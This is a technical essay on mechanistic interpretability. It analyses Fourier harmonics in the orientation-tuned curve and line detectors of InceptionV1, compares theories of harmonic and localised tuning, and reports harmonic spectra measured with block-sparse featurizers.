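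In this argument, symmetry makes the matrix circulant, and noise determines the gains. InceptionV1 passes activity through its layers only once, so its gains don't have to equal 1 and the insect result doesn't apply directly. The insect result is still a good model for claims about harmonics in weights, because it predicts specific gains and that prediction could have been wrong.

The closest match to this in InceptionV1's published weights may be the connection from colour-contrast detectors to line detectors. Olah and colleagues report that detectors of a colour change across the line excite a line detector, and detectors of a colour change along the line inhibit it, whatever the hues. Swapping the two hues is equivalent to a half turn, so the weight should be the same at $d$ and $d+180°$. In an idealised version with four orientations, the weights are 1 at 0° and 180° and −1 at 90° and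 270°. These are the values of $\cos 2d$, so harmonic 2 has a gain of 4, while the constant part and harmonic 1 have a gain of zero.

These weights seem to pick out the second harmonic. But four orientations can't distinguish harmonics above 2 from lower ones, so many functions of $d$, smooth or sharply peaked, would fit the same four values. Measuring the weights at eight or more orientations would show whether they follow a cosine.

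### Where the inputs lie in the window

A rotation turns the window of a convolution as well as the neurons' preferred orientations, so a circulant matrix describes the connections only if position doesn't matter.

Line detectors respond the same way after a half turn, so the patterns across them have only even harmonics. Curve detectors get part of their input from line detectors but have to distinguish an arch from a cup, which requires odd harmonics. The odd harmonics must come from where the lines lie in the window.

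To see this, let $W_a(\delta)$ be the weight from line detector $a$ at position $\delta$, measured from the centre of the window, and split it into two parts:

$$E_a(\delta)=\tfrac12\big[W_a(\delta)+W_a(-\delta)\big],\qquad O_a(\delta)=\tfrac12\big[W_a(\delta)-W_a(-\delta)\big].$$

Rotating the picture by a half turn around the centre moves whatever was at $\delta$ to $-\delta$, where the line detector responds to it just as before. The input through $E_a$ therefore stays the same and the input through $O_a$ changes sign, so $E_a$ can supply only even harmonics and $O_a$ only odd ones.

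For example, an arch detector might have a weight of 1 from horizontal lines at the top of the window, rising lines on the left and falling lines on the right, and 0 elsewhere. If each line detector responds with 1, an arch produces an input of 3. A half turn moves the horizontal line to the bottom and swaps the positions of the rising and falling lines, so the resulting cup produces an input of 0. The even parts of the weights contribute 1.5 to both inputs, while the odd parts contribute 1.5 for the arch and −1.5 for the cup.

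If the curve detector received all its line inputs at a single central position, as in a 1 × 1 convolution, the odd part would be zero and the detector would respond equally to arches and cups, whatever its weights. This assumes that line detectors are unaffected by any slight bend within their own small windows. Early curve detectors respond to the direction of the bend, so they can supply odd harmonics themselves.

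The general rule is an addition. Write the position in the window as a distance $r$ from the centre and an angle $\alpha$ around it. If the weights are fully rotationally symmetric, they depend only on $r$, on $\varphi_a-\varphi_b$ and on $\alpha-\varphi_b$. One can expand them into terms of the form

$$\cos\big(p(\varphi_a-\varphi_b)+q(\alpha-\varphi_b)\big),$$

along with the matching sines. As a function of the output neuron's orientation $\varphi_b$, such a term repeats $p+q$ times (or $|p+q|$, since $q$ can be negative). A pattern with harmonic $p$ across the input neurons and harmonic $q$ around the window therefore contributes to harmonic $p+q$ across the output neurons. For line detectors $p$ is even, so an odd output requires an odd $q$.

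Even if the symmetry is perfect, a second-harmonic pattern in one family can feed a first- or third-harmonic pattern in the next, because symmetry requires the harmonics of orientation and position to add up correctly but doesn't keep the harmonics of orientation separate. If harmonic 2 in one family fed almost exclusively into harmonic 2 in the next across a whole 5 × 5 window, that would be a fact about the weights that doesn't follow from symmetry alone.

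High-low frequency detectors fit the same rule. Their texture inputs don't depend on orientation, so $p=0$ and every harmonic comes from position. In an idealised detector, the weights on one side of the window are the negatives of those on the other. A half turn of the image then reverses the sign of the input, so apart from the constant, the input can contain only odd harmonics.

In 3b, the most important outputs of these detectors go to neurons that respond to object boundaries. Of the twenty 3b neurons with the strongest overall weights from the family, eight take part in boundary detection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that these neurons respond mostly regardless of which side has the fine texture. The neuron 3b:345, for example, gets strong excitation along a vertical line from detectors of a frequency change in either direction. The weights for two opposite orientations are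 nearly equal, so the odd harmonics cancel, provided the pattern of positions is also unchanged by a half turn.

If the input to the high-low frequency detectors had only odd harmonics, the even harmonics that remain come from the ReLU. As with complex Gabor detectors, opposite inputs $x$ and $-x$ add up to $|x|$ after the ReLU, given equal weights and no constant term. Without the ReLU, they would cancel. The weights select the even harmonics that the ReLU has produced, so neither the weights nor the ReLU alone explains the boundary detectors.

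This is probably the clearest published sign that weights in a trained classifier treat odd and even harmonics differently. Harmonics 4, 6 and so on survive in the same way as the second, so the weights described here establish only the split between odd and even. Fel and colleagues go further and say that families which repeat after 180° read the second harmonic.

### Square grids and incomplete families

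A square pixel grid can be rotated exactly only in steps of 90°, so even networks built to be equivariant are not fully symmetric. *GMR-Conv* (2025) tests a convolution designed to handle rotation. It rotates an image to twelve angles and rotates the resulting activations back. The activations were more uniform than those of an ordinary network, but they still showed a strict pattern that repeated every 90°.

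If quarter turns are the only exact symmetry, some harmonics can mix. A quarter turn shifts the phase of harmonic 1 by 90° and that of harmonic 3 by 270°, which is the same as −90°. The symmetry doesn't distinguish these two harmonics, so weights that respect it can turn one into the other. They can also mix harmonic 4 with the constant part, but they can't turn harmonic 1 into harmonic 2, whose phase shifts by 180°. The pixel grid may therefore contribute to a third harmonic in a way that it doesn't contribute to a second. The size of this effect in InceptionV1 is unknown. The argument about line detectors is safer because it uses only half turns, which map a square grid onto itself.

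The families also have too few members for a clean Fourier transform. The ten curve detectors in 3b have several gaps between them, and even one gap matters. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the patterns $\cos\varphi_k$ and $\cos2\varphi_k$ are orthogonal. Removing the neuron at 0° changes the cosine of the angle between them to −1/3, so a standard Fourier transform over the remaining seven would partly mix the two harmonics. Olah and colleagues also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception of its own, which an analysis of the whole family could miss.

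### How to look for harmonics in trained weights

Apparently no one has published a Fourier decomposition of a trained vision model's weights over its neurons' preferred orientations, although researchers have done comparable work on networks that learn modular addition. Models of the brain often use harmonic weights, but researchers build these in. In *Emergent tuning heterogeneity in cortical circuits is sensitive to cellular neuronal dynamics* (2025), for example, connections between neurons follow a constant plus $\cos 2\Delta\varphi$, which gives tuning that repeats every 180°. *Mathematical derivation of wave propagation properties in hierarchical neural networks* (2023) arranges neurons in a ring and likewise imposes a matrix whose eigenvectors are Fourier modes.

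The closest study of trained image classifiers, *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge et al., 2025), instead averages all the kernels in a layer and compares this mean kernel with copies of itself after quarter turns, half turns and reflections. In VGG-16 and Inception-V3, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, the mean kernels were mostly symmetric after the first layer. An untrained VGG-16 lacked this symmetry, and a version trained to count heads developed much less of it.

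Rotated families would help explain this result, because the average of four kernels at quarter turns from one another is exactly symmetric under quarter turns. But a layer of round blobs would also have a symmetric mean kernel, without containing any oriented family. Averaging over neurons also removes the preferred orientations needed to calculate the gains. Alsallakh and colleagues found sharp drops in symmetry at layers that skip positions, and traced them to uneven padding at the image border. Anyone doing a Fourier analysis would have to check for the same artefact.

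An analysis of the curve detectors in 3a and 3b could go as follows.

1. **Find each neuron's preferred orientation.** One way is to show the network drawn curves and fit a bump to each tuning curve. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) fits such a bump to each neuron in a model of the fly's visual system, with parameters for its position, width, height and baseline. That fit covers 180°, and curve detectors would need 360°. The labels matter a great deal. In *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes*, the matrix of connections between two types of fly neuron has no visible circulant structure in its unsorted form, and sorting by cell type alone does not reveal the rotational symmetry either. The researchers also had to sort the neurons by preferred direction. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues show that, among eight neurons,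 a circuit for harmonic 3 is the same as one for harmonic 1 with the neurons in a different order.

2. **Put the weights in a common frame.** For the 5 × 5 branch of 3b, this means multiplying the two sets of weights together, with the usual neglect of the ReLU between them. One then turns each kernel back by the preferred orientation of its output neuron. Except at multiples of 90°, this requires interpolating between pixels, and a 5 × 5 kernel doesn't offer many pixels to work with.

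3. **Test the symmetry first.** A single function of $r$, $\varphi_a-\varphi_b$ and $\alpha-\varphi_b$ should predict the weights of every pair in the two families. The natural comparison is the same fit after shuffling the neurons' orientations. If the real labels do no better than shuffled ones, there is no point in calculating gains.

4. **Fit the harmonics at the measured orientations.** Least squares can do this without pretending that the neurons are evenly spaced. The fit should keep $p$ and $q$ separate, so that one can see which harmonics come from the neurons' orientations and which from their positions. It should also leave out some pairs of neurons to test its predictions on.

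5. **Compare the result with a simpler description.** The obvious rival is excitation from similar orientations plus inhibition from the opposite one. If a few harmonics predict the held-out weights better than this does, with no more parameters, the weights favour the harmonic description. If the two do equally well, there is little reason to prefer harmonics.

One could also avoid families altogether by starting from the activations. After finding the plane of each harmonic in a layer's response to curves, one could measure how strongly the weights of each neuron in the next layer project onto each plane. This would include neurons with several unrelated functions, which the ten clean curve detectors leave out, and would not require assigning every input neuron a single preferred orientation.

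A network with enforced symmetry would make a useful control. Olah and colleagues trained one on ImageNet in which half the neurons came in sixteen rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. They made no effort to tune it and describe its accuracy as abysmal, but it still learned analogues of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. Each family has sixteen copies exactly 22.5° apart, with no gaps, so it can separate harmonics up to 8. The family's gains would be much easier to measure than InceptionV1's and would show which harmonics training favours when the architecture already supplies the symmetry.

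## Why training might produce harmonics or localised detectors

Several theories explain why a trained network might represent an angle in an orderly way. One, based on invariance, predicts neurons that respond in pure harmonics, while another, based on non-negative activations, predicts localised tuning. A third, based on symmetry in the training data, describes a layer as a whole but does not predict how individual neurons respond.

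### Invariance and the Fourier basis

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a certain class of models, invariance to a finite group forces the weights to be harmonics. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the $N$ rotations by multiples of $360°/N$.

The argument is easiest to follow for a single neuron whose input is $N$ numbers arranged around a circle. The neuron computes $\sigma(\sum_j w_j x_j)$ with complex weights $w_j$, and a rotation moves every input one place around the circle.

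1. Shifting the inputs has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If the output is invariant, the shifted weights therefore compute the same function as the original ones.
2. In this class of models, two weight vectors of equal length that compute the same function can differ only by a phase, which is a complex number $c$ of size 1. So $w_{j+1}=c\,w_j$.
3. After $N$ shifts the weights are back where they started, so $c^N=1$. The only solutions are $c=e^{2\pi i k/N}$ with $k$ a whole number, which gives

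$$w_j=w_0\,e^{2\pi i k j/N}.$$

The real part of these weights is a cosine that repeats $k$ times around the circle, and the imaginary part is the matching sine. A layer of $N$ such neurons with orthogonal weight vectors computes the complete Fourier transform. The theorem also covers groups in which the order of operations matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. For these groups, matrices replace $c$.

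The argument depends mostly on the property in step 2, which Marchetti and colleagues call *unitary symmetries*. A neuron that outputs $|\sum_j w_jx_j|^2$ has this property because the squared magnitude discards only the phase.

They also prove a version for models that are only nearly invariant and have nearly orthogonal weights. The weights of such a model still determine which transformation results from combining any two. The permitted error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of transformations, so a fine set of rotations requires more accurate invariance than a coarse one.

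The researchers trained small networks of the squared-magnitude type on pairs of random signals, in which the second signal was a transformed copy of the first. The loss penalised any difference between the two outputs, and an extra term pushed the weights towards orthogonality. The trained weights gave the correct table of combinations for all three groups tested: the six rotations of a hexagon, three independent on-off switches, and the six rotations and reflections of a triangle. When the researchers added noise to the second signal, most runs succeeded up to a noise level of about 0.5 standard deviations, above which accuracy fell sharply. These results confirm the theorem for networks that meet its assumptions. But the networks were not trained on photographs, and the loss directly rewarded both invariance and orthogonality.

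An ordinary classifier such as InceptionV1 doesn't meet the assumptions. Its weights are real, and the only real numbers with absolute value 1 are 1 and −1, so a single neuron would need weights that are constant around the circle or alternate in sign. Any other harmonic takes a pair of real neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine. For a single neuron, the proof also requires that no other input close to zero produces the same output as zero, but an ordinary ReLU outputs zero for every negative input.

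For networks with several layers, the proof requires the later layers to give each first-layer neuron a different weight, at least for inputs near zero. Marchetti and colleagues note that this holds for almost any set of weights chosen at random. But equal weights are one of the simplest ways to get invariance. A circle neuron that weights ten evenly spaced curve neurons equally is invariant to turns of 36°, although every neuron feeding into it has a localised tuning curve. Step 2 fails for this circuit because rotating all its weights swaps the neurons with one another rather than changing their phases.

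It's also doubtful that image classifiers are invariant to rotation. Theodosis and Ba (2022), in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, trained a small network on upright handwritten digits. It classified 97.75% of upright test digits correctly, but only 36.89% of rotated ones. Two versions whose filters came in rotated copies did hardly any better on rotated digits, at 37.02% and 37.4%, probably because nothing forced the final layer to treat the copies alike. ImageNet photographs are mostly upright too, so training put little pressure on InceptionV1 to become invariant as a whole, even if some of its neurons did.

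### Networks with harmonics built in

A real image is a grid of pixels, not a single circle, but one can divide it into rings around a centre. The argument above then applies to each ring. Because a neuron has only one phase $c$, its weights must have the same harmonic on every ring, though their size can vary from ring to ring. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, had already built a network out of filters of this kind:

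$$W_m(r,\phi)=R(r)\,e^{i(m\phi+\beta)}.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the filter's centre and $\phi$ is the angle around it. Training sets the radial profile $R$ and the offset $\beta$, while the designers fix the whole number $m$, called the rotation order. Rotating the image patch by $\theta$ around the filter's centre multiplies the response by $e^{im\theta}$. This keeps the size of the response the same and turns its phase $m$ times for each full turn of the image. The real part, plotted against $\theta$, contains only harmonic $m$. If $m=0$, rotating the patch does not change the response.

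Applying a filter of order $m$ to the output of a filter of order $n$ gives a response of order $m+n$, the same addition of harmonics that holds for symmetric weights between two layers. The designers make the orders along every path through the network add up to zero so that the output is invariant. They also keep responses of different orders in separate streams, because these turn at different speeds and their sum would not turn in a simple way. They mostly used orders 0 and 1, and achieved the best result at the time on a benchmark of rotated digits.

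The design needs its own version of the ReLU, which acts on the size of a complex response and leaves the phase alone:

$$\text{ReLU}(X+b)\,e^{i\phi},$$

where $X$ is the size of the response, $\phi$ now stands for its phase and $b$ is a learned constant. An ordinary ReLU applied to the real part would create new harmonics. Worrall and colleagues showed that a network can classify images with pure harmonics, but they imposed the harmonics, so their results can't show whether ordinary training would find them. InceptionV1's ordinary ReLUs make it hard to keep a response in one harmonic for more than a layer.

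### Symmetry in the training data

Harmonics can also come from the data, even when the network isn't required to be invariant. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studies this in language models, where the names of the months lie on a circle in activation space.

Their theory concerns word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models approximately reproduce a matrix $M$ whose entry for two words measures how much more often they occur together than by chance. The principal components of the embeddings (the directions of greatest variance) follow the leading eigenvectors of $M$. If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, $M$ is circulant, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines of the time of year.

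The researchers found that the entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with the gap between them. Let $\sigma$ be the distance over which they fall by a factor of $e$, as a fraction of half the circle. In the limit of many evenly spaced words, harmonic $n$ then has an amplitude of

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2}}.$$

Amplitude always falls as $n$ rises. If $\sigma=0.5$, the entries fall by a factor of $e$ every quarter of the circle, and squaring the amplitudes gives the first three harmonics about 54%, 17% and 8% of the variance. Even for very large $\sigma$, the first harmonic's share stays below 61%. This account therefore predicts sizeable second and third harmonics by default, at least for an exponential fall-off.

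The symmetry doesn't have to be exact. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other groups and repeat the test on months with 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Averaging over pairs of months the same distance apart accounted for 87% of the variation in the matrix. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the plane of the first harmonic, where the ideal is 30°, and 66° apart in the plane of the second, where the ideal is 60°.

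Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another, and the months still formed a circle. The many other seasonal words, such as "ski", were enough to reconstruct the order of the months. With enough seasonal words, changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

For curves, the corresponding condition is that image statistics depend only on the difference between two orientations. Photographs satisfy this only approximately, because horizons, buildings and upright objects give them more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones. Worrall and colleagues describe natural image statistics as invariant to translation, but don't claim the same for rotation.

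If horizontal and vertical edges are equally over-represented, this excess repeats every 90° and varies mainly as $\cos4\theta$. Multiplying $\cos n\theta$ by $\cos4\theta$ produces waves with $n+4$ and $n-4$ repetitions, so the excess would mix harmonic 1 with harmonics 3 and 5. It would also mix harmonic 2 with harmonic 6 and make the sine and cosine parts of harmonic 2 different sizes. If horizontals and verticals differ in number, the excess also varies partly as $\cos2\theta$, which still mixes odd harmonics only with odd ones and even with even. Mixing harmonic 1 with harmonic 2 would require a difference between opposite orientations, such as more arches than cups. Such a difference may well exist, since gravity and overhead light distinguish up from down.

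The two cases differ more in their training objectives than in the unevenness of the edges. A word embedding reproduces the statistics of its data almost directly, while InceptionV1 was trained to predict labels and could ignore any regularity that didn't help. The link between natural images and oriented filters is also open to doubt. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) notes that people often attribute these filters to the dominance of oriented contours in natural images, but it also cites earlier work in which networks trained on random noise learned them.

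More importantly, symmetry in the data predicts the principal components of a layer, not the responses of its neurons. Suppose that a layer has many evenly spaced neurons with the same localised tuning curve $f$. The similarity between its responses to two curves is

$$\sum_k f(\theta-\varphi_k)\,f(\theta'-\varphi_k),$$

which depends almost entirely on $\theta-\theta'$. The principal components of this layer are therefore sines and cosines, although none of its neurons has a sinusoidal tuning curve. Finding sinusoids in a layer's principal components can't decide between harmonic neurons and localised ones.

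### Non-negative neurons and localised tuning

Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, derive localised tuning from two assumptions. A network should give similar outputs to similar inputs, and the activation of a neuron can't be negative. If $x_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $y_t$ the vector of output activations, their simplest version maximises

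$$\sum_{t,t'}(x_t\cdot x_{t'}-\alpha)\,(y_t\cdot y_{t'}),\qquad y_t\ge0,$$

with a limit on the length of each $y_t$. The number $\alpha$ is a threshold. Pairs of inputs with a similarity above $\alpha$ should have outputs that point in the same direction, and pairs below it should have outputs that overlap as little as possible. Two non-negative vectors can have zero overlap only if no neuron is active in both. Dissimilar inputs therefore activate different neurons, so each neuron ends up with its own limited range of inputs.

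For inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the researchers find a solution in which each neuron has the tuning curve

$$u(\theta)=A\,\max\big(0,\;\cos(\theta-\varphi)-\cos\psi\big).$$

This is the top of a cosine centred on the neuron's preferred orientation $\varphi$, reaching zero at distance $\psi$ on either side. Together the neurons *tile* the circle with overlapping bumps.

The threshold determines the width. At the optimum, a neuron's activation is proportional to the average of $(\cos(\theta-\theta')-\alpha)\,u(\theta')$ over all $\theta'$, with negative values replaced by zero. Before that replacement, the average is always a cosine minus a constant, whatever the shape of $u$. Matching the constant to $\cos\psi$ gives

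$$\alpha=\frac{\cos\psi\,(\psi-\sin\psi\cos\psi)}{2(\sin\psi-\psi\cos\psi)},$$

with $\psi$ in radians. A threshold of zero gives bumps 180° wide. Bumps 90° wide at the base, about the width of InceptionV1's curve neurons, require a threshold of about 0.67. The theory therefore explains why there is a bump but leaves its width to a free parameter.

If activations can be negative, the best solution to the basic version of the problem, which has no threshold, is instead to project the inputs onto their principal components. For a circle, these are the sine and cosine, and any rotated pair of axes in the same plane works equally well. The same data and the same aim of preserving similarity can therefore give individual neurons either localised tuning or sinusoidal responses, depending on whether activations must be non-negative.

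The tiling also appears in less regular data. Sengupta and colleagues bent the circle into the outline of a rabbit and, separately, clustered the inputs around four points a quarter turn apart, which is also where extra horizontal and vertical edges would lie. Tiling persisted in both cases, although strong clustering gradually turned it into a separate group of neurons for each cluster. A related version of the method, applied to 100 images of a teapot from different angles, produced neurons that each responded to a range of viewpoints. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules Derived From Nonnegative Similarity Matching* (2019) reports the same for 71 photographs of a shoe rotated in steps of 5°. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders also tend to break a continuous path of activations into many overlapping pieces.

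### Comparison with InceptionV1

| Account | Predicted response of one neuron to a rotating curve | Main mismatch with InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marchetti and colleagues | One pure harmonic, or a flat line once the neuron discards the phase | Real weights, ordinary ReLUs, little pressure for full invariance |
| Worrall and colleagues | One pure harmonic, by design | No built-in harmonics |
| Karkada and colleagues | None, only sinusoidal components across the layer | Trained on labels, with uneven orientations in the data |
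| Sengupta and colleagues | One bump | Trained on labels, not to preserve similarity |

The ten curve neurons in 3b have localised tuning curves, each of which mixes many harmonics, and this favours the tiling account. A neuron that passed a pure second harmonic through a ReLU would have two equal peaks half a turn apart, and none of the ten does. The double curve detectors might have such peaks if their two preferred orientations were 180° apart, but a neuron that combines two ordinary bumps would also be expected to have two peaks. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that real networks often have localised versions of harmonics, such as Gabor filters, and that their theory would need extending to cover them.

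The match with tiling is weaker support than it seems. InceptionV1 has non-negative activations, but it was not trained to preserve similarity. Localised curve neurons may have emerged because a detector for one arc is useful for recognising wheels and cups. Researchers also picked the ten neurons for their clean tuning, and these neurons leave gaps at some orientations, whereas the ideal solution on a circle covers every orientation equally.

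A layer could also contain both kinds of neuron. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) describes fully connected networks whose neurons fell into two groups after training, one with localised weights and one with oscillating weights. The weights followed these patterns across position rather than orientation, but they show that the same training run can produce both kinds of neuron.

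The tiling solution makes a more specific prediction, testable in InceptionV1. Before the ReLU, each neuron's input should be a cosine (the first harmonic) minus a constant, and the ReLU should create all the higher harmonics. For a bump 90° wide, the input at the opposite orientation should be about 5.8 times as far below zero as the peak is above it. The input to neuron 3b:379 has roughly this shape. But the early curve detectors that feed it are already localised, so some higher harmonics could reach it through the weights. Measuring its input for drawn curves at every orientation would show how many do.

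Changing the activation function would test the role of non-negativity more directly. One could train the same architecture on the same photographs with a function that allows negative outputs, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and measure the tuning curves again. If single bumps became rare while the layer's principal components stayed sinusoidal, non-negativity would be the likely cause of localised tuning. If the bumps remained, they would more likely come from the shapes that help the network tell labels apart.

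## Finding higher harmonics in a block of directions

The harmonics discussed so far came from reasoning about published tuning curves and weights. Fel and colleagues measured them directly by rotating a drawn curve and splitting InceptionV1's response into Fourier components. They used a more general method for finding features that need several directions at once.

### From single directions to blocks

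Many interpretability researchers break activations into features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature, and its weight measures how strongly that feature is present. The weights usually pass through a ReLU, so they can't be negative.

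A single direction works well for a feature that varies only in strength, but poorly for the orientation of a curve. The first harmonic alone normally takes up two directions, and each further harmonic with its own plane takes up two more.

Fel and colleagues therefore start from a different assumption about activations, which is that each one is a sum of points on a few low-dimensional shapes, or manifolds:

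$$x=\sum_{g\in S}m_g+\varepsilon,\qquad m_g=z_gD_g.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector, $S$ is the small set of features present in it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The point $m_g$ lies on the manifold of feature $g$, which lies in a $b$-dimensional subspace. The $b$ rows of the matrix $D_g$ are directions that span this subspace, and $z_g$ lists the coordinates of $m_g$ along them.

A *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) learns these groups of directions, called blocks. The researchers built three versions and used the *Grassmannian* BSF for curves. (A Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension.) In this version, the directions within each block have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The featurizer processes an activation vector in three steps.

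1. It projects $x$ onto every block, which gives the coordinates $z_g=\gamma\,xD_g^\top$. The positive number $\gamma$ is the same for all blocks.
2. It calculates the length $\|z_g\|$ for each block, keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest lengths, and sets all the coordinates of the others to zero.
3. It adds up the contributions $z_gD_g$ of the remaining blocks to get a reconstruction $\hat x$.

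Training adjusts the directions and $\gamma$ to make $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ small. An extra loss term trains the blocks that narrowly missed selection to reconstruct whatever the selected ones left out. The encoder is *tied*, meaning the same directions turn activations into coordinates and back. The directions within a block gradually drift from right angles during training, so the researchers made them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

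Suppose one block has coordinates 0.6 and −0.8 and another has 0.7 and 0.1. Their lengths are 1 and about 0.71, so with $k=1$ the BSF keeps the first block, including its negative coordinate. An SAE with the same four directions, a ReLU and a limit of one active direction would keep only the 0.7 from the second block.

The coordinates have to be able to go negative. On the circle $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, both coordinates are positive only between 0° and 90°, so a ReLU would set at least one of them to zero on the other three-quarters of the circle. Without a ReLU, the vector $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ has length 1 and the block can stay active at every orientation. Fel and colleagues report that removing the ReLU mattered for all three versions.

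They also justify selecting whole blocks with a probability argument. Suppose that each feature is present with probability $\pi$, that the coordinates of a present feature are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable set of coordinates is then the one that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,N_{\text{active}},\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V_b\Big),$$

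where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active blocks and $V_b$ is the volume of the ball in $b$ dimensions. The penalty counts blocks, so a block pays the same price whether it uses one of its coordinates or all of them. An SAE pays for each direction separately. In practice the Grassmannian BSF fixes the number of active blocks at $k$ and has no $\lambda$.

This argument doesn't depend on the manifold being a circle or any other particular shape. A BSF learns which subspace contains a manifold, and a researcher then has to find the shape by looking at where the activations fall. Therefore, nothing in the training favours harmonics of θ.

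### Reading a block

Like an SAE weight, the length $\|z_g\|$ measures how strongly a feature is present. The position within the block shows which variant of the feature is present. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, Fel and colleagues found a block for hands holding an object. Positions in this block run smoothly from the wrist to the fingertips.

A block's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. As *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains, rotating the axes inside a block, along with its encoder, doesn't change the subspace, the reconstruction or the block's length. Two training runs could therefore learn the same subspace with different coordinates. To get meaningful axes, Fel and colleagues use the principal components of the block's contributions.

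The harmonic spectrum depends on the contribution $m_g$, a vector in the original activation space, so rotating the block's axes does not change $m_g$ or the spectrum.

Length and position are less separate when a response has several harmonics. The length stays constant as the curve rotates if the harmonics' planes are at right angles and each harmonic traces a circle. If the planes overlap, the length can vary with θ even though the curve remains equally visible.

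### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so Fel and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data. They made 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight segments, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. They placed each feature in a randomly oriented subspace of one to three dimensions, and made each data point by adding random points from four features. The dimensions of the subspaces add up to about 237, nearly twice the dimension of the whole space, so the subspaces can't all be at right angles to each other.

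The researchers trained on 300,000 data points and scored each method on 100,000 new ones. For each feature, they picked the block whose activity best matched the feature's presence and reconstructed the feature's contribution from that block alone. The score was $R^2$, the fraction of the contribution's variance that the reconstruction explained.

The three BSFs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 reached by an oracle that was given the true subspaces and the list of active features. A standard SAE scored about 0.53, even though the researchers let it combine as many of its best-fitting directions as each feature had dimensions.

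Two other recent methods with multi-dimensional features did worse than the BSFs. A mixture of factor analysers scored only 0.38, because it attributes each activation to one subspace and the data points were sums of four. When Fel and colleagues let several of its learned subspaces add up, the score rose to 0.88. The subspaces were mostly good, and most of the method's difficulty came from combining them incorrectly.

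This test favoured BSFs because the data was noiseless and followed their assumptions exactly, and because the researchers reported results from the best settings in a sweep. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test on similar data and got a mean $R^2$ of 0.77 for the Grassmannian BSF, against 0.36 for an SAE. Grouping the SAE's directions after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. They used three-dimensional blocks throughout, which may explain some of the gap between their result and the original.

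They also found that some features split between two blocks, which captured almost perpendicular parts of the same shape. In ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds, every feature ended up in a single block at least once, but many of the curved ones split in other runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't help. Allowing more active blocks than there were features in each data point made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that two blocks sometimes learn the same feature early in training and then diverge as each specialises in what the other misses, but they say they don't fully understand the splitting.

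If the harmonics of a curve response lie in separate planes, such a split could put the first harmonic in one block and the second in another. Each block's spectrum would then describe only part of the response.

A block can also have more dimensions than a feature needs. Jerpelea and Ananthram sometimes found as many as three straight-line features sharing such a block. The curve experiment gave each block 16 dimensions, which makes a feature less likely to be split but leaves more room for unrelated ones.

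Splitting seems to be common in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) measured how fully a single DINOv3 block could reconstruct the difference between an object's activations and its background's. A block from an ordinary BSF reconstructed 19% of this difference on average, and one from a version trained with object labels reconstructed 46%. A curve block may leave out less of the response, since a category such as "dog" covers far more variety than the orientation of a curve, but it is worth checking how much.

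### The spectrum of a rotating curve

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF for InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see how many a curve would use. They drew synthetic curves in the style of Cammarata's experiments, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* had done to test SAE features, and rotated them through 360° in 1,800 steps of 0.2°.

One block stayed active at every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE features each cover only a narrow range. The researchers recorded the block's contribution at each orientation, $m(\theta)$, which traces out the curve manifold, and calculated the Fourier series of $m(\theta)$. They did the same for the raw response before the block processes it.

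| Share of variance over θ | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variance in the block's contribution. The second and third are large enough to change the shape of the response substantially. The second harmonic's amplitude is about 56% of the first's in the block and 77% in the raw response.

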